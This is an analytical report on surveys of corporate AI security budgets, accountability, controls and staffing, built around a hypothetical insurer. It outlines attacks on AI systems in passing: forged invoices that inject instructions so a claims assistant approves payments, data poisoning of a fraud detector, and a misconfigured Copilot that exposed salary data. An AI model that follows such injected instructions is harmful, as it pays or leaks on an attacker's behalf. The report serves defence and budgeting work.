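About 71% had never tested their AI systems with simulated attacks, and 37% said that such testing was not a priority. AI systems at 74% drew data from outside sources. If the same CISOs answered the questions about outside data and prompt injection, at least 55% had systems that took in outside data but no detection of prompt injection. Some of that data may come from trusted suppliers, so the share exposed to untrusted data could be lower, but the figure does show that many organisations would be in the same position as the insurer.

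Smaller businesses have done less to defend their AI systems. DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which the UK government commissioned, used a representative sample that includes many firms too small to have a CISO. About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of those, 24% (roughly 7% of all businesses) had security practices to manage the risks of AI. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that a third had no plans to introduce any. Some of these businesses were only considering AI, so they had no AI systems to defend yet.

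*CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes rated their current risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8. The ratings came from the people who run the programmes, so they are weak evidence that the spending worked. A finance chief could also see a rating of 3.7 as a reason to stop increasing a successful CISO's budget.

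### Existing tools first

The security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about what companies use to protect their AI systems. Zeltser (2026) summarises the results in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. Respondents most often relied on general-purpose security tools and processes they already had, followed by features that AI and cloud providers build into their services, and then controls the organisation had built itself. They relied least often on products made specifically for AI security.

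The survey divided AI systems into eight kinds of asset, including models, training data and AI-generated code. Three that agents rely on were the least likely to have dedicated controls: the orchestration layer (which connects a model to tools and data), runtime data (the prompts, retrieved documents and memory an agent works from) and the agent's identity (the credentials it acts with). Yet respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their greatest worries.

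The ranking shows how often organisations use each tool, not how much they spend on it or how well it works. A finance chief can reasonably take the ranking as a sign that companies are saving money sensibly, while a CISO can just as reasonably suspect that many companies have assumed, without checking, that their old tools cover AI.

The argument for limiting spending has official support. SecurityBrief UK reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described strong authentication, network segregation and logging as relevant to AI projects. In December 2025, David C, an NCSC technical director, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He argued that no product can remove the risk, so organisations should concentrate on limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds.

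Yu and Zeltser's *The AI Defense Matrix* also assigns some work to ordinary tools. If an attack damages the computers that run a model, the company can use its general procedures to investigate and restore them. But for the orchestration layer, the framework lists tasks that older tools were not built for, such as testing for prompt injection and spotting unusual behaviour by agents.

The IANS figures support the CISO's suspicion. Access control can restrain an AI agent only if the company knows which accounts the agent uses and what they permit, yet only 21% of organisations kept an inventory of such accounts and 14% included them in access reviews. Smaller firms may also lack the older controls. In the UK government's survey, 47% of businesses used two-factor authentication and 30% monitored users. For many companies, the sensible first request is therefore staff time to extend existing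 controls to AI systems. A board may overlook this request because there is no new product to buy.

### What access control and logging can stop

Existing security controls are enough against some attacks but not others. One respondent to Grosse and colleagues' survey dismissed evasion because the organisation had multi-factor access, role-based permissions, logging, monitoring and encryption. Those measures make it hard for an intruder to alter stored data, but they don't stop an authorised customer from submitting a retouched photograph. The table applies the same reasoning to the insurer.

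| Attack | What access control and logging can do | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the pricing model's files | Keep most people away from the files and record who copies them | An employee who needs the files for work |
| Model extraction | Limit queries per account and reveal unusual volumes | A patient attacker with many accounts |
| Data poisoning | Limit who can change claims records and show who did | False claims sent in the normal way, or deliberate mislabelling by authorised staff |
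| Evasion | Preserve the photograph for later checks | A retouched photograph from a real customer |
| Membership inference | Restrict who can query the model | A few ordinary-looking queries from a permitted user |
| Indirect prompt injection | Limit the assistant's powers and record what it read and did | A harmful action within those powers |

Ordinary controls work best against theft, which has also caused some of the clearest recorded losses. These controls are weakest when the attacker uses the system as its owner intended. For example, the labellers who sabotaged their employer's partner were authorised to open the files.

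Prompt injection falls between these extremes. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its powers for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix ordinary confused deputies, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He recommends that when a model reads text from somebody, its powers should drop to that person's, a rule he takes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

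Under this rule, while the insurer's claims assistant was reading a repair shop's invoice, it could do only what the shop could do. It could record the invoice but not approve the payment. The insurer could enforce this with its existing permission system, but it would lose the automatic approvals that may have justified buying the assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) examines this trade-off between usefulness and security in ten case studies and offers designs that restrict agents without making them useless.

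A less drastic restriction could still change the budget. Suppose a limit on the assistant's total daily payments would reduce the loss in a successful attack from $10 million to $500,000. If an attack is certain and vulnerability is 20%, the first Gordon-Loeb formula recommends spending $347,000 without the limit and nothing more once it is in place. The limit has to apply to the total because an attacker facing a $9,000 cap per payment can send more invoices.

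An attacker usually needs several tries to get an injection right, so David C suggests watching for the model's failed attempts to use its tools, and possibly logging its full inputs and outputs. The 31% of organisations that log prompts could do some of this.

### Who is accountable

In Zeltser and Yu's survey, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

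Respondents in the unsettled group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. Zeltser concludes that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI, and advises them to start by choosing an owner. The conclusion is plausible, but the group was small, and an organisation that barely uses AI would have little reason to appoint an owner or buy controls.

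Accountability also varies with company size. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports another IANS and Artico survey, in which 514 CISOs said who was primarily accountable for AI governance.

| Annual revenue | CISO | Most common owner |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 26% | CISO |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 11% | Chief information officer (38%) |
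| $10 billion or more | 7% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

Between 15% and 19% in each group said that no single executive was accountable. Only 73 of the CISOs worked at the largest companies, so the 7% represents about five people. AI governance also covers more than defence against attackers, such as fairness and acceptable use, so a CISO without primary accountability for it may still have to protect the systems. At the largest companies, 65% had appointed a head of AI security, who usually also held another leadership job.

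*How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era*, a survey of 650 CISOs by the software vendor Splunk, gives a much higher figure, with 96% "responsible" for AI governance and risk management. The gap between 96% and 26% or less is probably due largely to wording, since many people can share a responsibility but only one can have primary accountability. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that a CISO has authority over AI security.

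Unclear accountability can stall a budget request before anyone discusses the threat. The risk can also go unfunded without explanation if no one is responsible for it. If the insurer's chief information officer owns AI governance, the CISO may be asking for money to reduce a risk that someone else is responsible for. The chief information officer may see defending the claims assistant as a security expense, while the CISO sees it as part of the assistant's cost.

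The British standards body BSI reports that good AI governance depends less on a title such as chief AI officer than on authority across departments and enough resources. The survey that Lagonsin describes fits this view. Among CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years, 81% controlled the AI security budget and 74% said that ownership of AI governance was clear. Among pessimists, the figures were 50% and 40%. Controlling the budget may make CISOs more confident, or companies that already take the risk seriously may be more willing to give them that control.

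## Surveys of security budgets

Surveys from 2026 differ on whether security budgets are growing. In September, Muncaster (2026), in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*, reported on a survey by IANS and Artico in which 55% of US security executives had flat or reduced budgets. Six weeks later, Zhang and Colby (2026), in *The New Security Agenda*, reported that 87% of the CISOs they surveyed expected cybersecurity spending to rise.

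### Seven surveys compared

Zhang and Colby did their survey for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. BCG worked with GLG, which connects clients with industry experts. The slides in BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) give the wording of several questions. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark* (2026) covers retail and hospitality companies, whose security teams use RH-ISAC to warn each other about threats. KPMG's *2026 Cybersecurity & Technology Risk Survey* (2026) covers large US organisations. The other two surveys in the table are from ETR (2026), a market research firm, and Wiz, a cloud security vendor that published *The 2026 CISO Budget Benchmark*.

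| Survey | Respondents | When | What the budget question covered | Main answer | What the surveyor sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico | 500 US security executives | Published September 2026 | Change in the 2026 budget; expected change in 2027 | 45% up, 45% flat, 10% down; 64% expect a rise in 2027 | Advice to CISOs (IANS); executive recruitment (Artico) |
| BCG | 302 cybersecurity leaders in several countries | March 2026 | "How will/has your company's cybersecurity spend changed year over year?" | Over 80% raising budgets into 2027; average growth of 12% in 2025 | Consulting |
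| Zhang and Colby | 100 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 employees | Published October 2026 | Expected change in spending for 2027 | 87% expect a rise | Nothing directly; Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, including security start-ups |
| RH-ISAC | 201 retail and hospitality CISOs | December 2025 | Expected change in the total security budget in the coming year | 54% up, 33% flat, 13% down | Membership; its partner IANS sells advice |
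| KPMG | 310 security leaders at US organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | 2026 | Share of the security budget that goes to AI-related initiatives | More than 11% of the budget at nearly 70% of organisations | Security consulting and managed services |
| ETR | 517 technology leaders who work on security | Published March 2026 | Planned change in the budget, in total and by category | 26% plan a rise of 10% or more, down from 40% in 2024 | Research for technology companies and investors |
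| Wiz | More than 300 security leaders | Before the 2026 budget year | Change in the current budget; expected change in 2026 | 85% up; nearly 90% expect another rise | Cloud security software |

### Why the answers differ

Some of the gap between 45% and 87% exists because the figures cover different years. The 45% is the share of companies whose budgets rose in 2026, while the 87% is a forecast for 2027. IANS and Artico also asked about 2027, and *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 64% expected an increase. Comparing forecasts for the same year cuts the gap from 42 percentage points to 23.

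Forecasts can also be too low. BCG reports that spending grew by 12% in 2025, although CISOs had expected 7%. BCG may not have surveyed CISOs at the same companies in both years, so a change in the sample could account for part of the difference.

Muncaster reports that the median change in security budgets in the IANS survey for 2026 was zero, while Lagonsin reports that budgets rose by 5% on average. Both are right. Fewer than half of the companies raised their budgets, so the median company had no increase. For the overall average to reach 5%, the 45% that did raise them must have done so by an average of at least 11%, and by more than that to offset cuts at other companies. The median is more useful to a finance chief who wants to know what a typical company did, and the average is more useful to a security vendor who wants to know how much more money there is to win.

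The surveys also differ on 2025, a year for which every company's budget was already known. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years* (2025) reports that 47% of CISOs in that year's IANS survey had an increase and that average growth was 4%. Wiz found increases at 85% of organisations, and BCG found average growth three times as high as IANS did. Timing cannot explain these gaps, so the surveys must have covered different kinds of company or measured budgets differently.

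In the 2026 IANS survey, 71% of venture-backed companies raised their security budgets, compared with 52% of publicly listed ones. Both shares are above the overall 45%, so other kinds of organisation must have been less likely to raise theirs. A survey that included many young technology companies would therefore find a larger share of budgets rising. But even if every company in the sample were venture-backed, only 71% would have reported increases, well below the shares that Wiz and Andreessen Horowitz found.

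Company size is a less convincing explanation. Zhang and Colby left out companies with 1,000 employees or fewer, but in RH-ISAC's survey the smallest companies, with revenue under $2 billion, were the most likely to expect an increase. Industry matters more to the hypothetical insurer. In 2025, IANS found above-average growth in financial services, insurance and technology, and some of the lowest increases in retail and hospitality. The insurer's CISO should ask for the insurance figures before accepting an all-industry average as a benchmark.

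Surveys differ greatly on the share of IT spending that goes to security. Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates* reports that security took 10.9% of IT spending in the 2025 IANS survey. RH-ISAC's average for the same year is 5.8%. RH-ISAC calculated its average from ranges and left out the top one, "10%+", which 19% of respondents had chosen, so the true average must be higher. Retailers may well also spend less on security than banks do.

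Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. RH-ISAC invited 335 members and 300 non-members, and heard from 193 members and eight non-members. (It gives the response rate for non-members as 0.026%, but eight out of 300 is 2.7%.) Its results therefore mostly describe companies that already take part in a security group. A venture capital firm or vendor that runs a survey probably hears most from CISOs willing to discuss new products, who are more likely to have money to spend.

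The highest shares come from organisations that benefit when companies buy security products, such as Wiz and Andreessen Horowitz. Exabeam (2026), another security vendor, reports increases at 95% of organisations. The choice of whom to survey could produce this pattern even if nobody shaded the results. IANS also has an interest, because it sells advice to CISOs, who can use evidence of tight budgets in negotiations. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) also found a 5% rise, which gives some support to IANS's average.

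A company can raise its security budget and still have little new money to spend. Suppose the insurer spends $10 million a year on security, with 37% going to staff and 35% to software, the averages in the IANS survey. A 5% increase adds $500,000. Pay rises of 3% would use $111,000, and a 7% increase in software prices would use $245,000. The remaining $144,000 would cover about a third of the $400,000 control in the earlier example, even though the CISO would be among the 45% with a rising budget.

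### Whether "AI" spending defends AI systems

In the IANS survey, 69% of respondents named AI as a priority for new money, far more than named anything else. Many of them were probably thinking of AI as a tool for security teams, so the result may not contradict the idea that CISOs struggle to fund the defense of AI systems. Lagonsin gives the category's full name as "AI for security", which suggests such tools. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) lists automating security operations and improving identity and access management as two areas of AI-related spending from the report. Also, 91% of the survey's respondents expected AI to make their teams more productive, which a filter that protects a chatbot from hostile text wouldn't do.

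The insurer could be one of the 69%, spend all its new money on software that sorts daily alerts, and still have a claims assistant that follows instructions in forged invoices.

The next table shows how far each survey separates spending on AI tools for security work from spending on the defence of AI systems.

| Survey | What it reports about AI | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico | 69% name "AI for security" as a priority for new money; AI security tooling takes 3% of the average budget | No. Either figure could include both |
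| BCG | AI is one reason budgets are rising | Not for spending. A separate question covers controls on AI systems |
| Zhang and Colby | All seven of the most popular initiatives for 2027 involve AI | For priorities, but not for amounts of money |
| RH-ISAC | Nearly 90% expect to invest more in "AI-related security initiatives" | No |
| KPMG | Nearly 70% put more than 11% of the budget into "AI-related initiatives" | No |
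| ETR | 59% plan to spend more on protecting language models and generative AI | Yes, though the category covers more than attacks |
| Wiz | 99% agree that AI will transform cloud security | No. The examples are mostly AI tools for security work |

BCG's slides distinguish "security for AI", "AI for security" and "AI-enabled threats", much as NIST's draft profile does, but they don't apply the distinction to spending. BCG asked respondents how they expected to change their spending on more than two dozen types of product, from firewalls to backup, and none of the types it names is protection for AI systems. A company that doubled its spending on testing its models would have had to record the increase under "other" or a broader type such as application security.

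The CISOs surveyed by Zhang and Colby gave two main reasons for expecting higher spending: AI-enabled threats and the new points of attack created by their own AI deployments. When they ranked their priorities for 2027, automating the security operations centre, the team that watches for intrusions, received the most first-place votes. Others put securing their own AI deployments first. This suggests that some CISOs now treat defending AI systems as their most urgent project, but their companies may still give it little money.

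ETR has the best evidence of planned spending on defence, because it asked about protecting language models and generative AI as a separate category. In its survey, 59% of organisations planned to increase spending in this category, more than in any other, including cloud security, which had led in earlier years. That figure does not show how large the increases will be, and spending that starts near zero can grow quickly and still be small. Some of the money may also go towards controlling employees rather than stopping attackers. ETR's respondents said their hardest data-protection problem was keeping sensitive data out of AI prompts, and a tool that blocks staff from pasting customer records into a public chatbot would fit the category.

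Wording may also explain why KPMG's figure is so much higher than the 3% in the IANS survey. For an insurer with a $10 million security budget, 3% is $300,000, while KPMG's threshold of 11% is $1.1 million. KPMG surveyed only large organisations, and "initiatives" could include tools, staff time, consultants and existing products with new AI features. A CISO who used KPMG's figure to argue that the insurer was far behind its competitors would be assuming that the money KPMG counted goes to defending AI systems.

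Other surveys have the same problem. PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025) puts AI first among budget priorities, at 36%. EY (2026) found that security leaders expect "AI solutions" to take a larger share of their budgets, but the study is mainly about using AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks.

Market forecasts can be more precise than surveys. *Gartner sees securing AI market hit USD $4.8bn in 2027* (Tarre, 2026) describes a forecast by Gartner, a research company, that counts only tools that protect AI models, applications and a company's internal use of AI. It excludes security products that merely use AI. Gartner expects sales of these tools to grow from $2.8 billion in 2026 to $4.8 billion in 2027. If the forecast is roughly right, companies are already paying for this protection and will soon pay much more.

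Even this definition is broader than defence against attackers, since it includes governance software and tools that control how employees use AI. The largest named segment, AI application security, accounts for $851 million of the 2027 total, and almost half is in a segment called "other". A sales forecast also can't show whether buyers received new money or moved it from other spending.

The Information's *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* reports that large companies have raised planned spending on monitoring employees' use of AI and on AI models that find software vulnerabilities. Neither purchase would screen the invoices that the insurer's claims assistant reads.

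### New money and moved money

Nearly 90% of respondents to RH-ISAC's survey expected their investment in AI-related security initiatives to rise over the next 12 to 18 months, and 43% expected a significant rise. The table shows how they described the effect of AI-related investment on their total security budget.

| Effect of AI-related security initiatives | Share of CISOs |
|---|---|
| No meaningful effect on the budget | 42% |
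| Existing money moves to AI, with no increase in the total | 28% |
| The budget rises moderately | 26% |
| Other security investments shrink | 3% |
| The budget rises significantly | 1% |

Only about 27% of respondents said that AI initiatives were bringing in additional money. In its summary, RH-ISAC says that AI security spending will rise "largely by reallocating existing budgets", but more respondents reported no meaningful effect than reported reallocation, probably because the sums are small. If AI security tooling takes 3% of a budget, increasing it by half adds only 1.5% to the total, which a CISO could reasonably describe as no meaningful effect.

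Among companies with revenue of at least $25 billion, 44% reported a moderate increase, compared with 21% of those with less than $2 billion. The 44% is imprecise because only about two dozen of the largest companies took part, but it fits the idea that a big AI programme is hard to protect with money left over from other projects.

BCG asked a similar question about the next three to five years. Its article says that most CISOs expected AI to push up spending for another one or two years before growth returned to normal, but the figure on its slide is 49%. Another 15% expected a lasting acceleration, and 18% expected AI mainly to move spending between categories. BCG asked about the effect of AI adoption on all cybersecurity spending, so respondents who expected to buy more AI tools could give the same answer as those who expected to defend more AI systems.

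How a company records the spending may also matter. In the IANS survey, about 70% of organisations that track AI as a separate budget line or subcategory had increased its funding. The share was 42% where AI was part of the general security budget, and 31% where the money came from IT, data or innovation budgets. A separate line could help a CISO by making a shortfall visible. But a company may create one because it has already decided to spend more. CISOs may also be less aware of increases in other departments' budgets.

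Adding a separate budget line costs almost nothing, so the insurer's CISO could propose one without first deciding which explanation is right. The CISO should divide the line into tools for the security team and protection for AI systems. The finance chief could then see how much of last year's "AI" money, if any, protected the claims assistant.

The surveys also offer some evidence about which arguments help secure larger budgets. Among IANS respondents whose budgets grew, 48% gave increased business or operational risk as the reason, and only 3% said the main reason was a major breach in their industry. RH-ISAC let respondents choose up to three reasons for an expected budget change. The most common reasons for an increase were company growth (37%) and the usual annual adjustment (34%), while 20% chose increased risk and 7% an incident or breach.

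These are CISOs' explanations, and the executives who approved the money might give others. Still, the explanations suggest that news of an attack on another company rarely wins a larger budget by itself. A CISO may do better by tying the request to something the company has already decided to do, such as letting the claims assistant handle twice as many invoices. KPMG found that 42% of security leaders struggle to show executives and boards the return on security investments.

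### Controls at 70 organisations

BCG's article reports that only 41% of respondents have formal AI governance policies, 23% monitor or log what their AI agents do, and fewer than 20% can detect prompt injection. The slides show that 70 of the 302 leaders surveyed answered the question about controls. These percentages, and all those in the next table, are shares of that group. The figures on budget growth and spending by product come from the full survey.

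| Control | Piloting | In use | Organisations using it (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal AI governance processes | 31% | 41% | 29 |
| Monitoring and logging of AI agents | 37% | 23% | 16 |
| Monitoring of shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval) | 24% | 19% | 13 |
| Guardrails for agents' actions | 34% | 17% | 12 |
| Prompt-injection detection | 27% | 16% | 11 |
| Governance of non-human identities | 31% | 13% | 9 |

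The 16% figure rests on only 11 organisations. Even if the 70 surveyed were a random sample, the true share with prompt-injection detection could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 26%. The IANS survey of 113 CISOs described earlier found a similar 19%, so a CISO can safely tell a board that most companies lack this control. If every pilot succeeded, the share would rise from 16% to 43%, and a finance chief could no longer refuse the request on the grounds that few competitors have the control.

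BCG also describes the controls as "well-correlated to better cybersecurity". It compared 18 organisations that had at least seven active controls with 26 that had three or fewer. For three kinds of threat, the shares that reported a significant impact were 24%, 29% and 18% in the group with more controls, and 46%, 36% and 30% in the group with fewer.

The widest gap, 24% against 46%, is the difference between about four of 18 organisations and 12 of 26. If controls made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in eight. The other two gaps are narrower and provide even weaker evidence.

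Larger samples would not show what caused the difference. A company with seven controls for AI probably also has more security staff, better records and more attentive executives, and any of these could reduce the harm from an attack. Elsewhere in the slides, BCG sorts companies by the maturity of their security, but it does not adjust this comparison for maturity.

Other biases could make controls look less effective than they are. As in the survey of 139 practitioners, some companies may have added controls because of an attack, and a company that hardly uses AI would have few controls and few incidents. Self-reporting could have the opposite effect, because respondents judged for themselves whether an impact was "significant", and someone who had persuaded the board to pay for seven controls might be reluctant to report that they had failed.

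BCG probably counted pilots as active controls. The 70 organisations had an average of only about two controls fully in use, too few for 18 to have seven or more and another 26 to have between four and six. Pilots usually cover a small part of a company, so they probably didn't halve the harm from any threat. A more likely explanation for the lower harm is that companies running many pilots are better managed.

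The threats are a poor match for the controls. Two of the three are data leaks to AI tools and shadow AI, which BCG classes as insider threats, mostly caused by negligence. BCG's article describes the third as the exploitation of AI vulnerabilities, but the slide that lists every threat in the survey instead has "AI-assisted vulnerability exploitation", in which attackers use AI to exploit weaknesses in any software. If both slides are based on the same answers, BCG compared controls on AI systems with harm from AI-enabled attacks and careless employees, and its result provides no evidence on whether prompt-injection detection would stop a forged invoice.

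## Surveys of security staff and skills

A company that buys prompt-injection detection still needs someone to set it up, check what it blocks and fix the weaknesses attackers try to exploit. If nobody at the hypothetical insurer can do this, more money for tools will do little to protect its claims assistant. In one recent survey, security executives named a lack of expertise as a barrier three times as often as a lack of money. A finance chief could take that as a reason to refuse a larger budget.

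### The work of defending AI systems

The insurer's security team would start by finding and listing the AI systems in use, including the claims assistant, the pricing model, the fraud detector and any chatbot a department had signed up for without asking. It would have to record which data and accounts each one can reach. The table shows this task and the four that follow from it.

| Task | What security staff usually know | What they may have to learn |
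|---|---|---|
| List the AI systems | How to search purchase records, network logs and account lists | Where a product keeps its prompts, retrieved documents and memory |
| Test models and agents | How to attack software and report the results | How to measure a system whose answers vary, and how to look for poisoned data |
| Limit agents' permissions | How to set up accounts, access rules and approval steps | How an agent combines harmless permissions into a harmful action |
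| Monitor | How to collect logs and investigate alerts | How to tell a hostile instruction from ordinary text, and an attack from a model's mistake |
| Respond to incidents | How to isolate machines, replace passwords and preserve evidence | How to find the text that misled a model, and whether to clear its memory or retrain it |

Much of this work requires no training in machine learning. Someone who tests the claims assistant with forged invoices mainly needs persistence and a good understanding of how the insurer pays claims. Checking whether a fraud ring has poisoned the fraud detector does require such training, because the tester has to retrain the model on different parts of the data and compare the results. The insurer rents its language model but trains its own fraud detector, so it needs machine-learning skills more for the fraud detector, even though that system is older and less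 fashionable.

Many companies have not finished the first task, which is to list the AI systems they use. Pentera, which sells security testing, commissioned a survey of 300 senior security executives at US companies with at least 3,000 employees (Pentera, 2026). In December 2025, 66% said they had limited visibility into how many AI systems their company used. Another 33% said they had good visibility but thought staff were probably using AI without approval, and none claimed full visibility. Making a list mostly takes time, so these answers may reflect overstretched teams as much as a lack of expertise.

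### What security specialists think of the risks

Security teams have begun to use language models, for example to summarise reports of new threats. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The participants were seven analysts, nine engineers, three red-teamers and six managers, four of whom were CISOs. Each sketched a workflow that included a language model and then rated five risks: invented answers, bias, leaks of sensitive data, performance that worsens over time, and staff relying too much on the model.

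Participants gave over-reliance the highest rating in almost every interview. They feared that a tired or inexperienced analyst would trust a model that had missed an intrusion. They were much less concerned about bias and worsening performance.

Thurner and colleagues wanted to ask about consequences rather than attack techniques, so their five risks did not include prompt injection or data poisoning, but many participants brought these up anyway. One red-teamer had used a misconfigured Copilot assistant to reach the salary data of every employee. An engineer rated the risk of attack as high for models open to the public and lower for private ones, but another red-teamer said that a model on the company's own server is still a target, and wanted "incident response playbooks for LLM attacks".

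The specialists Thurner and colleagues recruited took attacks on AI systems seriously but were less sure how the systems work. One engineer who used language models every day admitted not fully understanding them, and a manager said that security operations centres lack the expertise to fine-tune a model. The safeguards that participants found most feasible were keeping customers' data apart and hosting models privately, which their teams already knew how to do. All the participants had experience with language models, and most were in Western Europe, so the average security team may well know less.

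### Evidence of a shortage

The largest survey of security staff comes from ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies them. Its *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) surveyed 16,029 practitioners and managers. The skills they most often said their teams needed were AI (41%) and cloud security (36%). The share reporting critical or significant skills needs rose from 44% in 2024 to 59%, although the share with the right number of staff also rose, from 30% to 34%. ISC2 (2026) announced a new edition on 9 December 2026, so the 2025 figures are worth checking against it before a CISO quotes them.

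Like most of the budget surveys, this one doesn't separate defending AI systems from using AI tools, so we can't tell from the 41% how many teams lack people who can defend a chatbot. Only 27% of hiring managers were prioritising AI skills, slightly fewer than prioritised cloud security, while 44% of professionals thought AI skills were in high demand.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, found shortages of people as well as skills. ISACA (2025) reports that 55% of security teams were understaffed and 65% had unfilled posts. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025) surveyed more than 3,800 professionals, 38% of whom said that an entry-level post took three to six months to fill. ISACA's *Sizing up the State of Cyber* (2026) discusses the 2026 edition.

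Ordinary turnover could explain much of ISACA's 65% figure without any special shortage. A team of 20 that loses two people a year and takes four and a half months to replace each one has an average of 0.75 vacancies. If people leave independently of one another, the team has at least one vacancy about 53% of the time.

*The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), from the security training company SANS, emphasises skills. It summarises a survey of about 1,000 people, in which 60% of organisations said their teams lacked the right skills to defend against current threats and 27% reported breaches directly tied to such gaps. ISC2, ISACA and SANS all earn money from training or certification, so each has an interest in finding that existing staff need more of it.

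### Headcount forecasts and job advertisements

Most CISOs do not expect AI to shrink their teams. Muncaster reports that in the 2026 IANS survey, 69% expected no headcount cuts because of AI, and 81% thought AI would create a need for new roles and skills. Of the CISOs Zhang and Colby surveyed, nearly half expected their headcount to grow in 2027, about half expected no change and 4% expected cuts.

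Neither survey counted posts for defending AI systems. Zhang and Colby attribute the expected growth to a wish to investigate more alerts, test more applications and fix vulnerabilities sooner. An engineer hired to test applications might spend some time on the claims assistant, or might spend the whole year on the insurer's website. The 81% figure is a forecast of need, which a finance chief has not yet agreed to pay for. Even a new head of AI security often has another leadership job, so the appointment may not add a person to the staff.

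*AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026), however, covers a report by the security vendor Barracuda on employers that are cutting security roles. The recruitment firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counts 235,786 US job advertisements in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. But 2025 had unusually many advertisements, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. Advertisements also fall when fewer people leave their jobs, so teams could be stable or even growing despite the drop.

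Job advertisements for the people best placed to attack an AI system also fell. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, advertisements for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, dropped by 26.6%, and those for red-teamers by 12.4%. A CISO with money to hire may therefore find experienced testers more easily than talk of a shortage suggests.

Two counts of security job advertisements that mention AI differ widely. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group, found AI skills in 28.5% of security advertisements in the G7 countries, up from 14.2% a year earlier. CyberSN found AI or machine-learning terms in 14.6% of US advertisements, down half a percentage point from the year before, although the monthly figure had reached 20% by September. The counts cover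 different countries and use different search terms, and a CISO who quoted only the doubling would be choosing the more dramatic one.

Neither count separates defending AI from using it. In CyberSN's category for offensive security, which includes testers, 23.3% of job advertisements mentioned AI, up 4.8 points. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 61% of practitioners now use AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025, so many of those employers may want testers who can use AI tools rather than people who can attack AI systems.

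### Hiring for an unsettled job

An insurer that decided to hire a specialist would first have to describe the job. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) reports ISC2 chief executive Scott Beale as saying that banks and hospitals still describe such jobs very differently. ISC2 has formed a coalition of employers and standards bodies to produce guidance on job descriptions and hiring for these roles. Beale hopes to have the first versions by spring 2027, which will probably be too late for a CISO preparing next year's budget.

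Without an agreed job description, the finance department has no standard salary to look up, and two applicants with the same title may have done different work, such as writing AI policies or training models. Certificates do not yet solve this problem. *ISC2 seeks input from IT pros for AI security certification* (Dubie, 2026) reports that ISC2 was still asking professionals in July 2026 what its certification should cover. ISACA already offers a certification in AI security management, but a qualification for managers is weak evidence that someone can break an AI agent.

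Because the threat is new, few companies have knowingly dealt with an attack on an AI agent, so an employer who insists on candidates who have handled one will rule out almost everybody. In a Cisco survey that SC Media describes, 49% of employers struggled to find junior candidates with hands-on experience of AI agents, and 48% struggled to find technical depth in security. The insurer could instead test applicants by giving each one a copy of the claims assistant and an afternoon to make it approve a false invoice. The public red-teaming competitions drew hundreds of people who can do something similar, many of whom may never have held a security job.

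The new employee's knowledge will also need updating. Bromiley reports that 73% of practitioners said AI had changed their team's training requirements, compared with 51% a year earlier. Someone who learned prompt injection on 2024 chatbots would have seen little of agents that read email, keep memories and make payments. The budget for the post should therefore include study time every year, which a finance chief may not expect for a highly paid expert.

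### Hiring, retraining, lending and buying

The table compares the insurer's alternatives to creating a new post, with shares from the ISC2 and ISACA surveys where they apply. Those shares cover all security skills, not only AI skills.

| Option | How common it is | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a specialist | 65% of teams already have unfilled posts | Brings new skills and stays to use them | Takes months, and a hiring freeze can stop it |
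| Retrain security staff | 28% give staff time to study during working hours | They know the company's systems | Their other work waits |
| Move people into security from other teams | 22% (ISC2) or 29% (ISACA) train them | A model builder brings machine-learning skills | They have to learn how attackers think |
| Lend security staff to AI teams | Not counted separately | They can change a design before release | The security team loses them for weeks |
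| Buy services | 20% outsource work and 17% use temporary contractors | Quick to start and easy to stop | The knowledge leaves with the supplier |

Moving people into security has become less common. ISACA's figure fell from 41% to 29% in a year, even though 46% of respondents said more than half of their current security staff had come from other fields. This looks like a missed opportunity for securing AI systems, because the people who built the fraud detector already have the skill the security team would find hardest to learn. However, the team that owns the detector may not want to lose them.

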